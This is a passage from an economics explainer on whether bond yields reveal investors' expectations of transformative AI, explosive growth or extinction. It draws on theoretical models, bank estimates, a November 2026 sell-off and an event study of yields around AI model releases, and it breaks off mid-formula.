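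In Chow and colleagues' regressions, real yields rose by an average of 0.56 percentage points for each additional point of expected growth. But for expected growth alone to explain the 1.2-point rise since February, investors would have had to raise their forecast of annual growth over the next decade by about 2.2 points. Ma puts current real growth at about 2 percent, so investors would have to expect growth to double.

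Ordinary optimism about growth is especially hard to distinguish from a belief in transformative AI. With a curvature of 1, certainty that growth will be 0.7 percentage points a year faster raises the ten-year yield as much as a ten percent chance of explosive growth does. An investor who expects AI to be about as useful as the internet could therefore push yields up as much as one who sees a small chance of transformative AI.

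### ING's estimate

On October 1, 2026, strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They named inflation and government deficits as the main causes. They attributed about 70 percent of AI's share to expectations of higher productivity and about 25 percent to AI companies' borrowing.

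ING also compared the present with the dot-com boom, when people had high hopes for technology and the ten-year real yield was 4 percent. The yield was about 2.9 percent at the time of the comparison, but ING's strategists thought the case for higher productivity was "arguably" stronger now. The News International reports the percentage split without the calculation behind it. The split is best treated as an informed judgment, because any such split depends on a model of what yields would have been without AI.

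The chance of transformative AI implied by ING's estimate depends on which period counts as the recent rise. The ten-year real yield rose by about 1.2 points between late February and the beginning of October. A fifth of that is 0.24 points, and 70 percent of the fifth is 0.17 points, which matches the effect of a 2.5 percent chance of explosive growth. Measured from December 2021, the productivity part would be about 0.55 points, which matches an 8 percent chance. But ING was writing about productivity in general, and its estimate does not assume that anyone expects growth of 30 percent. If ordinary productivity gains explain most of the productivity part, the implied chances are much lower.

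### The November 2026 sell-off

AI shares fell sharply in the week of the midterm elections in November 2026, as investors worried about tighter rules and permits for data centers. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, called the sell-off a "natural experiment". If AI had been pushing long yields up, they should have fallen as enthusiasm faded.

Brooks ran two tests. One used the monthly jobs report, published on the Friday of that week. Employers had added 165,000 jobs against a forecast of 70,000, a surprise 1.2 times the usual size. The two-year yield rose by 5 basis points, more than usual after a surprise that large. Brooks argued that if American growth depended on AI, the response should have been weaker than usual, because investors would have been worrying about the sell-off.

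The other test used the forward rate for years 11 to 20 (the 10y10y). Two-year and ten-year yields fell during the week, but this forward rate didn't. Brooks concluded that long yields are high because of "mounting fiscal stress, not because of AI".

The forward rate covers the ten years after 2036, so it is a reasonable measure of fiscal risk but a poor measure of beliefs about transformative AI by 2036. Suppose investors lowered their estimated chance of transformative AI by 2036 from ten percent to five, and expected no chance of it arriving later. In the growth case, the ten-year yield would fall by 0.35 percentage points and the forward rate by about 0.18. In the extinction case, the ten-year yield would fall by 0.54 points and the forward rate wouldn't change. Changes in beliefs about AI should therefore affect the ten-year yield more, and that yield fell.

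That fall is not good evidence for AI either. Investors often buy Treasuries when shares drop, whatever the cause, and Ma notes that they had been seeking safety in Treasuries in the weeks before Brooks wrote. An unexpectedly strong jobs report pushed in the opposite direction on the last day of the week. A natural experiment works best when only one thing changes, but that week had an election, a fall in shares and the jobs report.

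The news may also have had little to do with transformative AI. Stricter permits would delay data centers and hurt the companies that build them. An investor could sell shares in those companies and still think transformative AI is as likely as before, or only a year or two further away.

Even in a clean experiment, an effect of realistic size would be hard to detect in one week. If AI has added 0.24 points to the ten-year yield since February, as ING's estimate suggests, and the sell-off reversed a quarter of that, the yield would fall by 0.06 points. The ten-year TIPS yield typically moves by about 0.11 points in a week. It rose from 2.63 percent on November 6 to 2.91 percent on November 13, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). One week of data is enough to tell that investors did not suddenly give up a strong belief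 in AI, since that would move yields by several tenths of a point, but not whether AI accounts for none of the rise since 2022 or a fifth of it.

The fall in bond yields on one day, October 15, supports the opposite conclusion. The ten-year nominal yield fell by 9 basis points and the thirty-year by 10, despite two reports of higher inflation than expected. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the fall to doubts about whether the AI investment boom could last. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, a data-center company, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar that week. The consulting firm Gartner had also estimated that data-center operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to earn healthy returns but would take in only $3.6 trillion.

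Yardeni's reading is plausible, and it suggests that AI investment had been holding yields up. But he offered it the same day, to explain a single day's move. The move on October 15 suggests that AI matters for long yields, while the first week of November suggests that it doesn't, so the conclusion depends on which dates are chosen.

### Companies that build and households that save less

Most of this debate concerns companies. When they borrow or use their own cash to build data centers, they compete with other borrowers for savings, which raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue instead that savers lend less if they expect to be rich or dead within a few years. A yield of 2.95 percent is consistent with either explanation, so it can't show which one is right.

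Companies that borrow to build data centers can raise real interest rates even if no one expects transformative AI. The owner of a data center only needs to expect that customers will pay for its services, and the lender only needs to expect repayment. A Kiplinger columnist forecasts that the AI build-out will reach 3 to 5 percent of American GDP before long, which is enough to affect interest rates even if AI never raises growth by more than a fraction of a percentage point.

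The two effects move investment in opposite directions. If companies want to build more, total investment rises, and higher interest rates attract the extra savings to pay for it, from home or abroad. If households save less, they consume more, and higher rates lead companies to invest less. The United States is clearly in an investment boom, so companies' demand for savings must be part of the explanation. But a boom in data centers could hide a fall in household saving, particularly if foreigners supplied the difference.

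Data on household saving would not settle the matter either. Rising AI share prices make shareholders wealthier, and people tend to spend more of their income when their wealth rises. Shareholders would therefore save less even if they had never considered 30 percent growth or extinction. An analyst would need to find that people with reason to expect transformative AI had cut their saving by more than the gains in share prices could explain.

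Bond spreads help somewhat more in distinguishing the effect of savers' beliefs from that of companies' borrowing. Savers who expect riches or extinction should want higher yields on every bond, including Treasuries, so their beliefs need not widen the spread between technology companies' yields and the government's. Heavy borrowing by technology companies should widen that spread, and PIMCO finds that it has. The wider spread is a sign of companies' borrowing, though doubts about whether they can repay would also widen it. It doesn't show whether savers' beliefs have raised all yields together.

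The effects can also reinforce each other. Some investors may be paying for data centers because they expect transformative AI. The effects would be easier to tell apart if construction stopped, because companies' demand for savings would fall within a year or two, while savers who still expected transformative AI would continue to want higher yields.

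## Why the predicted rise may be small, absent or reversed

Savers who expect transformative AI want higher yields if they think it will make them rich or kill them. But some may expect it to take their jobs while making other people rich, which would give them good reason to save more. Economists have proposed several other ways in which growth from AI could leave real rates flat or lower them, and one in which rates rise far more than standard theory predicts. The standard prediction for a ten percent chance of explosive growth is a rise of only 0.7 percentage points in the ten-year yield, so a modest opposing effect could cancel it.

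### When some savers lose

The standard prediction assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Bond prices depend on how much savers would value an extra dollar if AI arrives, compared with if it doesn't. They would value it less if AI made them rich and more if it made them poorer, so a fairly small chance of loss can outweigh a larger chance of riches.

Suppose utility is logarithmic and transformative AI has a ten percent chance of arriving by the end of 2036. If it arrives, each saver has a 40 percent chance of ending up with half of what they would otherwise have consumed, and a 60 percent chance of sharing in 30 percent growth. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to a saver whose consumption has halved. To one who shares in the growth, it is worth a third as much on average. Over both outcomes, the dollar's relative value is:

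0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 1.0

A dollar is therefore worth the same, on average, whether or not AI arrives, so the ten-year yield does not change. The table shows the change in the yield for other chances of loss, and for a curvature of 2.

| Chance that arrival halves a saver's consumption | Change in the ten-year yield, curvature of 1 | Change in the ten-year yield, curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.69 points | +0.86 points |
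| 20 percent | +0.34 points | +0.06 points |
| 40 percent | 0 | −0.68 points |
| 60 percent | −0.33 points | −1.37 points |

With a curvature of 2, halving a saver's consumption makes a dollar worth four times as much to them, and a 22 percent chance of that loss is enough to cancel the rise. With a curvature of 5, a 3 percent chance is enough. Higher curvature makes yields rise more if everyone gains, but can make them fall if some savers might lose, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict without knowing the curvature.

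The chance of loss that cancels the rise is the same whether investors put the chance of arrival at five, ten or fifteen percent. With log utility and a 40 percent chance of loss, the ten-year yield would be identical in all three cases, so one could not infer from it which chance of arrival investors believed.

Yields also have further to fall than to rise, because the value of a future dollar can't drop below zero but can increase without limit as people become poorer. The floor at zero limits the rise in yields to 1.05 percentage points at a ten percent chance of transformative AI. If the unlucky savers lost nine tenths of their consumption instead of half, a 7 percent chance of being one of them would cancel the rise in yields even with log utility.

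Losses of this kind can also hide extinction risk by offsetting its effect on yields. With log utility, a five percent chance that AI halves savers' consumption lowers the predicted ten-year yield by as much as a five percent chance of extinction raises it. If investors thought the two outcomes equally likely, the predicted yield would not change.

Chow and colleagues responded to the inequality objection in their original post by pointing out that asset prices roughly reflect an average across investors, weighted by wealth. If a small elite expected to become very rich, its members would want to save less and borrow more now, and their preferences would dominate that average because they have most of the money. Chow and colleagues also thought that 30 percent growth across the whole economy would not be possible without equally widespread benefits.

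The point about wealthy investors holds only if they can borrow as much as they like. If lenders won't accept future AI riches as collateral, people who expect those riches can sell the bonds they own but can't borrow much. The interest rate then depends mainly on whoever most wants to save, who may well be someone afraid of losing a job. The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues includes a version of the Ramsey rule, taken from Auclert, Rognlie and Straub, in which the response of rates to growth depends on how closely that saver's income follows total income. In this version, growth raises rates as long as the two incomes rise together, but would lower rates if AI pushed them in opposite directions.

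The claim about widespread benefits is more persuasive, at least for growth of 30 percent. After five years of it, the economy would be about four times as large as it would have been without AI. A saver's share of the total would have to fall by 88 percent to leave them with only half the consumption they had expected. With slower growth, a much smaller fall would have the same effect, so the objection is strongest for AI that doesn't count as transformative here.

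### AI shares as insurance

Savers who fear being left behind could protect themselves by buying shares in AI companies. If they could insure themselves fully, only total consumption would matter for interest rates, and the standard prediction would hold. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), full insurance is impossible because founders and early investors hold much of the equity in AI companies, and other future owners have not yet started their companies.

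Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave AI agents an outline, and they developed the model and wrote most of the paper. In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25 percent less. Publicly traded AI shares gain from the advance, so households pay extra for them as partial insurance. When the advance has a 1 percent chance each year, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times.

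The paper reports share prices but no interest rate, although the same assumptions imply one. With a curvature of 4, a 25 percent loss makes a dollar worth 3.16 times as much. A one-year bond then costs:

P = 0.96 × 1.02⁻⁴ × [0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16] = 0.906

Here 0.96 is the discount for impatience and 1.02 is ordinary growth. The safe real rate is 10.4 percent; it would be 12.8 percent if the advance were impossible. Because the household faces the same risks every year, the rate is the same at every maturity.

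A 1 percent yearly chance is close to a ten percent chance by 2036, so in this example the ten-year yield falls by 2.4 points instead of rising by 0.7. Most of that fall comes from the high curvature of the utility function, and with log utility the fall would be only about 0.35 points. A model with a safe rate above 10 percent also fits actual bond yields badly, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

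Extinction risk makes the predicted fall in the safe rate smaller. If a fifth of the advances ended in extinction, the rate would fall by 1.7 percentage points instead of 2.4. It would rise only if more than about 68 percent did.

Chen warns in a preface that one proposition, about when households would try to block AI, is wrong as written, but this does not affect the bond calculation. The section on government transfers helps in judging how likely savers are to lose. In one example, AI raises output tenfold but cuts the typical household's share so much that its consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners, with 27 percent of the proceeds wasted, would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level.

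If transformative AI produced an enormous gain, a government could turn most losers into winners by redistributing even a modest part of it. Savers who expected such redistribution would have less reason to save. Whether they would expect it depends on politics, not only on the growth rate.

### Maresca's two predictions

Maresca's 2026 model similarly implies lower rates. According to the abstract posted on Marginal Revolution, AI automates most human labor and economic growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect on shares, widens from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. By contrast, the Ramsey rule with 1 percent impatience and log utility would imply a real rate of about 12 percent at 11 percent growth.

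Andrews and Farboodi explain that the result depends on who buys the bonds. In the model, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. If those who buy safe bonds own few shares and earn less from their work, their consumption can fall while the economy booms. They want to save more, and the extra demand for bonds lowers the rate. Shareholders may still earn very high returns.

The fall to near zero occurs in an economy that already has the AI. The effect on today's yields is also negative but "muted for all maturities", even if businesses adopt AI quickly. On this account, yields might fall only slightly even if investors took AI very seriously, so an analyst should not expect a large fall as a sign of AI. The model does not show what would happen with explosive growth, because its growth rate is well below 30 percent.

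Maresca had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. AI also takes over human labor in his model, but a household's share of the income from AI labor depends on how much capital it owns when the AI arrives. Households therefore compete to own capital beforehand. In the baseline version, a household that is 10 percent richer when the AI arrives gets 10 percent more AI labor.

A rush to save would raise interest rates because only capital, not bonds, gives a household a claim on AI labor. At ordinary interest rates, every household would want to borrow to buy more capital, so the rate on bonds has to rise until borrowing for this purpose no longer pays. Meanwhile, the ordinary return on capital falls because there is so much more of it. All households start out equally rich and save equally, so none becomes richer than the others.

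The table gives the interest rates in the first year for two sets of forecasts of when AI will arrive.

| Forecast and maturity | Without the race | With the race |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, one year | 3.05 percent | 9.85 percent |
| Cotra, thirty years | 7.21 percent | 12.22 percent |
| Metaculus, one year | 3.07 percent | 16.34 percent |
| Metaculus, thirty years | 5.66 percent | 12.47 percent |

The prospect of growth hardly affects one-year rates in the standard calculation, but the race for capital raises them by 7 to 13 percentage points. People who have too little capital at next year's possible deadline would be worse off for a very long time.

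These results also imply that households save about 80 percent of the economy's output. Maresca calls this "admittedly extreme" and expects borrowing limits and ordinary human behavior to moderate it. Cotra's forecast gives a much higher chance of transformative AI by 2036 than ten percent. The extra return from owning capital is smaller when AI is less likely to arrive, so the race would probably add less to interest rates at ten percent.

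The two models differ mainly in who can buy the assets that gain from AI. Competition for these assets pushes rates up if every household can buy them and expects a share of the gains, but fear of losing out pushes rates down if the people who buy safe bonds are largely unable to buy them. Both groups probably exist, and neither model shows how much weight each should get.

### Richer people who save more

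Rates could also fall without making anyone poorer. In Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI moves income from workers, who spend all their wages, to capitalists, who save more of their wealth as it grows. Their consumption is:

c = κW^φ

If capitalists consume κW^φ, where W is their wealth, κ is a constant and φ is less than 1, their saving will grow faster than their spending as AI makes them richer, and the interest rate will eventually fall. With φ at 0.5, for example, quadrupling their wealth would only double their consumption.

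The economy in this model can settle in either of two stable states, one with little capital, no AI and a high interest rate, and another with a lot of capital, widespread use of AI and a low interest rate. Optimism can move the economy from the first state to the second, because high share prices encourage companies to invest, and the investment creates the wealth and saving that later justify the prices. A loss of confidence during the transition can cause a crash.

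Caballero finds that rates stay high early in the boom and fall sharply only later. At first, investment uses up resources and consumption lags. Consumption then grows quickly as it catches up, which keeps rates high for the reason Chow and colleagues give. His result differs from theirs only in the later years, when the capitalists in his model have so much wealth that their saving pushes rates down.

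The prediction for a ten-year bond depends on how much of the decade each phase lasts, and the model is not designed to predict their timing. It also describes a move to a higher level of capital, after which growth stops, so it fits a large boom better than sustained 30 percent growth. Its clearest implication is that high rates during an AI investment boom do not imply that rates will stay high.

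Weak or delayed investment can offset some of AI's upward effect on rates. In the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) finds that data-center spending pushes rates up but that weaker investment in housing cancels the effect for now. Companies might also delay projects until they know what AI will be able to do. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Raj Chetty in which good news about future productivity lowers rates because companies that can't reverse an investment prefer to wait. Technology companies are not waiting, but their potential customers could be.

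### Safer government debt

Growth from AI could lower Treasury yields by improving the government's finances, even if it raised the return that savers want on a perfectly safe loan. Hanno Lustig makes this argument with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Future primary surpluses (tax revenue minus all spending except interest) ultimately back government debt, and faster growth raises revenue much more than it raises spending.

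The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue, while mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending on Medicare and Medicaid depends mainly on how many people are old or sick, and pensions already being paid rise with prices instead of wages.

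Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. They estimate that nominal Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points as a result, although a breakdown later in their post gives 101 for the same case. The difference probably comes from how they convert prices to yields. The $1.3 trillion gain is about 4 percent of the debt's $32.1 trillion market value. Yields would fall by about 100 basis points if the debt's price changes by 4 percent for each percentage point of yield, and by about 70 if it changes by 6 percent.

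In the breakdown, 39 of the 101 basis points of this fall come from lower expected inflation, which reduces nominal yields but not real ones. The rest comes from a lower term premium and from investors accepting less interest for the convenience of holding Treasuries.

The calculation already assumes that real interest rates rise with growth, by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth in the long run. Without that assumption, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. The argument therefore includes the main claim of Chow and colleagues about safe rates and adds a separate effect on the risk of lending to the government.

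The biggest weakness of this argument is that Congress could spend the extra revenue or cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. The CBO also forecasts deficits over the next thirty years with a present value of $12.5 trillion, so the debt's entire value has to come from surpluses after 2055. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the AI news they studied, which is another reason for doubt.

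Even if the argument is right, it matters more for ordinary growth than for a small chance of explosive growth. Suppose fear of default adds one percentage point to the ten-year yield, and transformative AI would remove that fear. A ten percent chance of transformative AI would then lower the yield by no more than about 0.1 points, because there would still be a 90 percent chance that the government's finances stayed the same. If investors became confident that AI would add half a point to growth every year, they might reduce the premium by much more. The bond investor PIMCO seems to have such ordinary growth in mind when it suggests that AI could lower the neutral rate over the next several years by improving expected government finances and increasing precautionary saving.

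### When growth doesn't make money less valuable

All the standard predictions rely on an extra dollar being worth less to people once they are richer. That may not hold if people care mostly about how they compare with others. Chow and colleagues consider the extreme case where a person's utility depends only on the difference between their own consumption and the average. If growth makes everyone four times as rich, no one gains relative to anyone else and an extra dollar is worth as much as before, so nobody has a reason to save less and rates do not move.

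The result depends on that extreme assumption. If people instead have log utility over their own consumption minus 90 percent of the average, quadrupling everyone's consumption also quadruples that difference. An extra dollar is then worth a quarter as much, just as it would be if people ignored each other. In this version, concern for status affects the predicted rise only if it is total. Other versions, in which people adjust slowly to what those around them consume, could reduce the rise without removing it.

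New goods are a more serious problem for the argument. Philip Trammell has shown that if new products keep appearing, an extra dollar can stay valuable however much people consume. Someone four times as rich as they are today would have little use for a fifth television but might pay a great deal for a treatment that slows aging. A person who expected such treatments in the 2030s would want to have money then.

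New goods would have to be very valuable to cancel the predicted rise. In the log-utility example, the arrival of transformative AI reduces the average value of a dollar to a third of what it would have been. If new goods made a dollar twice as valuable as it would be with today's products, the ten-year yield would rise by 0.34 percentage points instead of 0.69. If they made it three times as valuable, the yield would not change, and if they made it more valuable than that, the yield would fall.

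Nicholas Decker goes further in the argument that Marginal Revolution quoted. He imagines that prices stay the same while quality improves greatly, so that a dollar buys more satisfaction later and people save more. He concludes that "the coming of AGI could be heralded by falling interest rates". The example of a better television at the same price does not fit inflation-linked bonds well, because statisticians count many improvements in quality as price cuts, which would reduce the payments on those bonds. The argument works better for products that price indexes miss, such as a cure for a disease that doctors can't treat today.

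Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions. They argue that growth raises rates whenever it makes an extra dollar less valuable, which they consider the usual case. They show that this conclusion also holds in models where each generation saves for its own old age.

### What happens to the extinction effect

Most of these mechanisms concern what people will consume after AI arrives, so they don't apply if nobody survives. The table summarizes their effects.

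| Mechanism | Effect on real rates if AI brings growth | Whether extinction risk still raises rates |
|---|---|---|
| Some savers lose | Smaller rise, or a fall | Yes, but fear of loss can cancel it |
| Race to own capital | Much larger rise | Maresca's model leaves extinction out |
| Richer people save more | High at first, lower later | Caballero's model leaves extinction out |
| Safer government debt | Lower Treasury yields | Yes |
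| Purely relative consumption | No rise | Yes |
| New goods | Smaller rise, none, or a fall | Yes |

Extinction risk would probably still raise the interest rate in Caballero's model, because it acts like extra impatience. But at a given level of wealth, an extra percentage point of impatience raises the long-run rate by less than a percentage point.

A risk of extinction makes future money worth less to people now, even if they plan only for survival. Someone could also object that people who fear extinction don't rush to spend their savings, since it may make more sense to plan for the futures in which they survive, the only ones in which their plans matter. But the Euler equation already gives weight only to those futures. If a person has a 90 percent chance of being alive to spend a dollar, that dollar is worth 10 percent less to them now than if survival were certain.

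It is harder to establish that people actually behave this way. Chow and colleagues found a few studies in which people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but thought the studies had severe limitations. If savers never think about extinction, the risk won't affect their saving. The same is true of explosive growth, so if savers don't look ahead, both effects could disappear.

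### Whether beliefs would reach prices

Bond prices can reflect expectations about the future even if not all households look ahead. Chow and colleagues point to a model by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron in which consumers are short-sighted but financial markets are not. A few well-informed traders could then move prices if they had enough money and a strong enough incentive to trade.

Under the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect all public information, because anyone who spots a mistaken price can profit by trading on it. Chow and colleagues thought that roughly $1 trillion was at stake in Treasury bonds, and they doubted that traders would pass it up.

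Chow and colleagues also gave two examples of market prices that seemed to reflect information the public lacked. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices appeared to indicate which company was responsible before any official finding. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461 percent after hydrogen bomb tests, and correctly inferred that the bombs used lithium, a fact that was still secret. Both cases concern what had already happened and which companies it affected, so they offer little guidance on whether markets can forecast an unprecedented event a decade ahead. Chow and colleagues listed tests of long-range market forecasts as work that still needed doing.

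The trillion-dollar estimate assumes that interest rates should be three percentage points higher. If investors behaved as though the chance of explosive growth by 2036 were 5 percent when the right figure was 15 percent, the ten-year yield would be too low by only 0.7 percentage points. The money at stake would then be about a quarter as much, roughly $250 billion. That is still a large sum, but any one trader's potential profit looks small relative to the risk.

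A trader can bet on higher rates by borrowing a ten-year bond, selling it and buying it back later, which makes a profit if the price has fallen. The price would fall by about 7 percent if the market's estimate of the chance of transformative AI rose from 5 to 15 percent. But ordinary movements in yields also change the price by about 7 percent in a typical year. Over five years they change it by about 16 percent, if each year's change is independent of the last, so a trader who had to wait that long for the estimate to rise would be risking a loss more than twice as large as the gain.

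Waiting also costs money. The trader owes the lender the interest on the bond but earns only a short-term rate on the cash from selling it. If long yields are one percentage point above short ones, the bet loses about 1 percent a year, and after five years only about 2 of the 7 percent would remain. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage, because they stop informed traders from correcting a price they know is wrong.

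The more an investor disagrees with the market, the more attractive the bet becomes. Chow and colleagues calculated that a fund betting against long Treasuries with threefold leverage would return 162 percent if rates rose by three percentage points. But leverage also magnifies losses, and an investor who can't cover them has to sell, even if rates later rise. Between October 2023 and September 2024, the thirty-year real yield fell by about 0.55 percentage points. A threefold bet against inflation-linked bonds whose price moves by 20 percent for each percentage point of yield would have lost about a third of its value over that period.

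Extinction creates a different obstacle, because nobody can collect on a bet after it happens. Someone who fears it can profit only if other investors become worried and bond prices fall while there is still time to spend the money. Chow and colleagues reply that this rules out the bet only if AI kills everyone almost overnight and investors don't see it coming. They add that borrowing to spend now makes sense even if rates never rise. But few people can borrow for thirty years at close to the government's rate, so such borrowing has little effect on Treasury yields.

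Expecting growth from AI also weakens a trader's incentive to bet on higher real rates. If the bet pays only after the AI has arrived, the trader will already be rich, and the winnings will be worth less to them. To be worth much, the winnings have to come earlier, while other investors are changing their minds.

Finally, prices reflect the beliefs of wealthy investors more than those of experts. Chow and colleagues argued that a rich minority could raise rates because the market weights beliefs by wealth, but this also means that AI researchers' beliefs count only in proportion to the money they control. Suppose investors with 5 percent of all wealth see a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2036, and the rest see a 5 percent chance. The weighted average is 7.25 percent, and the ten-year yield rises by only about 0.16 points more than if everyone believed 5 percent. Maresca notes that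 the forecasters he relies on probably think very differently about AI from the average household.

Basil Halperin described this gap in the Mercatus Center interview in March 2026. People in San Francisco were spending tens of billions of dollars and choosing careers on the belief that another industrial revolution was coming soon, while the thirty-year real rate was 2.75 percent. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but, in his view, far below what it would be if investors shared that belief. He sided with the markets, at least for the next five to ten years. In principle, people who forecast well make money and gain more influence over prices. That process works less well for transformative AI, which can arrive only once, than for recurring questions such as next quarter's inflation.

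Profits and losses so far don't show who is right either. The thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to about 3 percent in August 2026. A fund of inflation-linked bonds whose price falls by 20 percent for each percentage point rise in yield would have lost roughly 28 percent, before counting interest. Anyone who bet against such bonds in January 2023 because of AI could have made money, but tighter monetary policy and government borrowing could have produced the same profit without any change in other investors' beliefs about AI. Halperin himself attributes the post-pandemic rise in rates mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

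## How bond yields have moved around AI news

Too many things move real yields over several years for anyone to pick out the effect of AI. An event study avoids much of this problem by looking only at short periods around dated news. The neutral rate, the public debt and the age of the population hardly change in six weeks, so they can't explain much of a change in yields over that time. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know what the yield would normally be.

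Other news also arrives during those weeks. The ten-year TIPS yield typically moves by about 0.27 percentage points over 30 trading days, so we can learn very little from its movement around a single AI announcement. The average movement over 30 separate periods of that length would typically be only about 0.05 points from zero. Averaging therefore makes the effect of AI news much easier to detect, provided that other market-moving news doesn't tend to arrive at the same time.

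### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi used this method to study US government bonds around the release of new AI models. They chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare models' answers. They counted only major updates to each lab's main model, which gave them 30 release dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They preferred releases to events such as earnings announcements because releases show how fast AI is improving and have less to do with companies' profits.

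The baseline window runs from 30 trading days before an AI model's release to 30 days after it, and a shorter one uses 15 days on each side. The windows start early because outsiders sometimes see a model before the public does. For example, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many windows overlap. To separate the effects of neighboring releases, Andrews and Farboodi estimate this regression:

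change in yield on day t = Σ αⱼ × Nⱼ(t) + error

Here Nⱼ(t) is the number of releases for which day t is the jth trading day after release, with negative j for days before it. A day that comes five trading days after one release and ten before another has a predicted change of α₅ + α₋₁₀. The sum of the α's over the window is the total change around a typical release.

Thirty events are too few for the usual statistical formulas, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with what chance alone could produce. In a permutation test, they replaced the real release dates with random trading days 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same. This test assumes that labs choose their dates more or less at random within a year. A time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates and shifting the yield data forward or back by up to 199 trading days. This test needs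 data from long after each release, so it can use only the 22 dates before July 7, 2025, and is less likely to detect a real effect.

### Yields fell

Average Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities around AI model releases and were still lower six weeks afterward. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. Under the standard theory, yields should rise if new models make transformative AI seem closer. Andrews called the decline "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an article about an earlier version of the study that covered 15 release dates.

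However, some releases may have disappointed investors. To allow for this, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, the median forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that seemed to be good news about the pace of AI.

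The table gives each result's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if releases had no effect on yields. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The table's p-values account for the many maturities of nominal and inflation-linked bonds that Andrews and Farboodi tested.

| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
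|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, the evidence is moderate. Only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, and it comes from the shorter window. The p-values also aren't corrected for testing two windows. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value from each test, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. For the 17 good-news releases, the same correction gives 0.014 and 0.06, which is considerably stronger evidence.

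The two groups may not differ even though the result is significant for only one of them, because the smaller group gives a noisier estimate. A third test addresses this by ranking the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved. In the shorter window, the rank correlation for the ten-year TIPS yield is 0.61, meaning that yields usually fell more when the forecast moved further toward the present. The corrected p-value across all the bonds is 0.003. In the longer window, the correlation is 0.22 and the corrected p-value is 0.441.

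If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that they may not have been bad news overall. On a different Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the 17 good-news releases. Nearly all of that difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was above 95 percent after that.

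Yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which is earlier than METR got access to GPT-4.5. Rumors or earlier private testing might explain the early fall, but so might news unrelated to AI.

### How well the result holds up

Andrews and Farboodi checked in several ways whether the result holds up. One concern was that the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023 may have contributed to the fall in yields, since it came four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Dropping any single date leaves the fall around good-news releases about the same size. Without certain pairs or trios of dates, yields still fall, but the result is no longer statistically significant.

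The fall remained significant for longer maturities when they also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. It also remained significant for those maturities when they drew the random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions or government releases of data on inflation, jobs or retail sales. This makes it less likely that AI labs happened to release models around other events that lower yields.

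Yields fell around good-news releases in each of the sample's three periods, but each period had only three to nine such releases, so the estimates are imprecise. Adding 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek gave a similar pattern with weaker statistical support.

All of these checks except the one that added Meta and DeepSeek used only nominal Treasury yields, but the argument about transformative AI concerns real yields. The checks make it more likely that bond yields moved around the releases, but they are weaker evidence of how much of that movement was in real interest rates.

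### From yields to beliefs

To translate the fall into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use a simplified version of the Euler equation for forward rates that start ten years after a release:

forward rate = ρ + δ + σg − ½σ²n × Var

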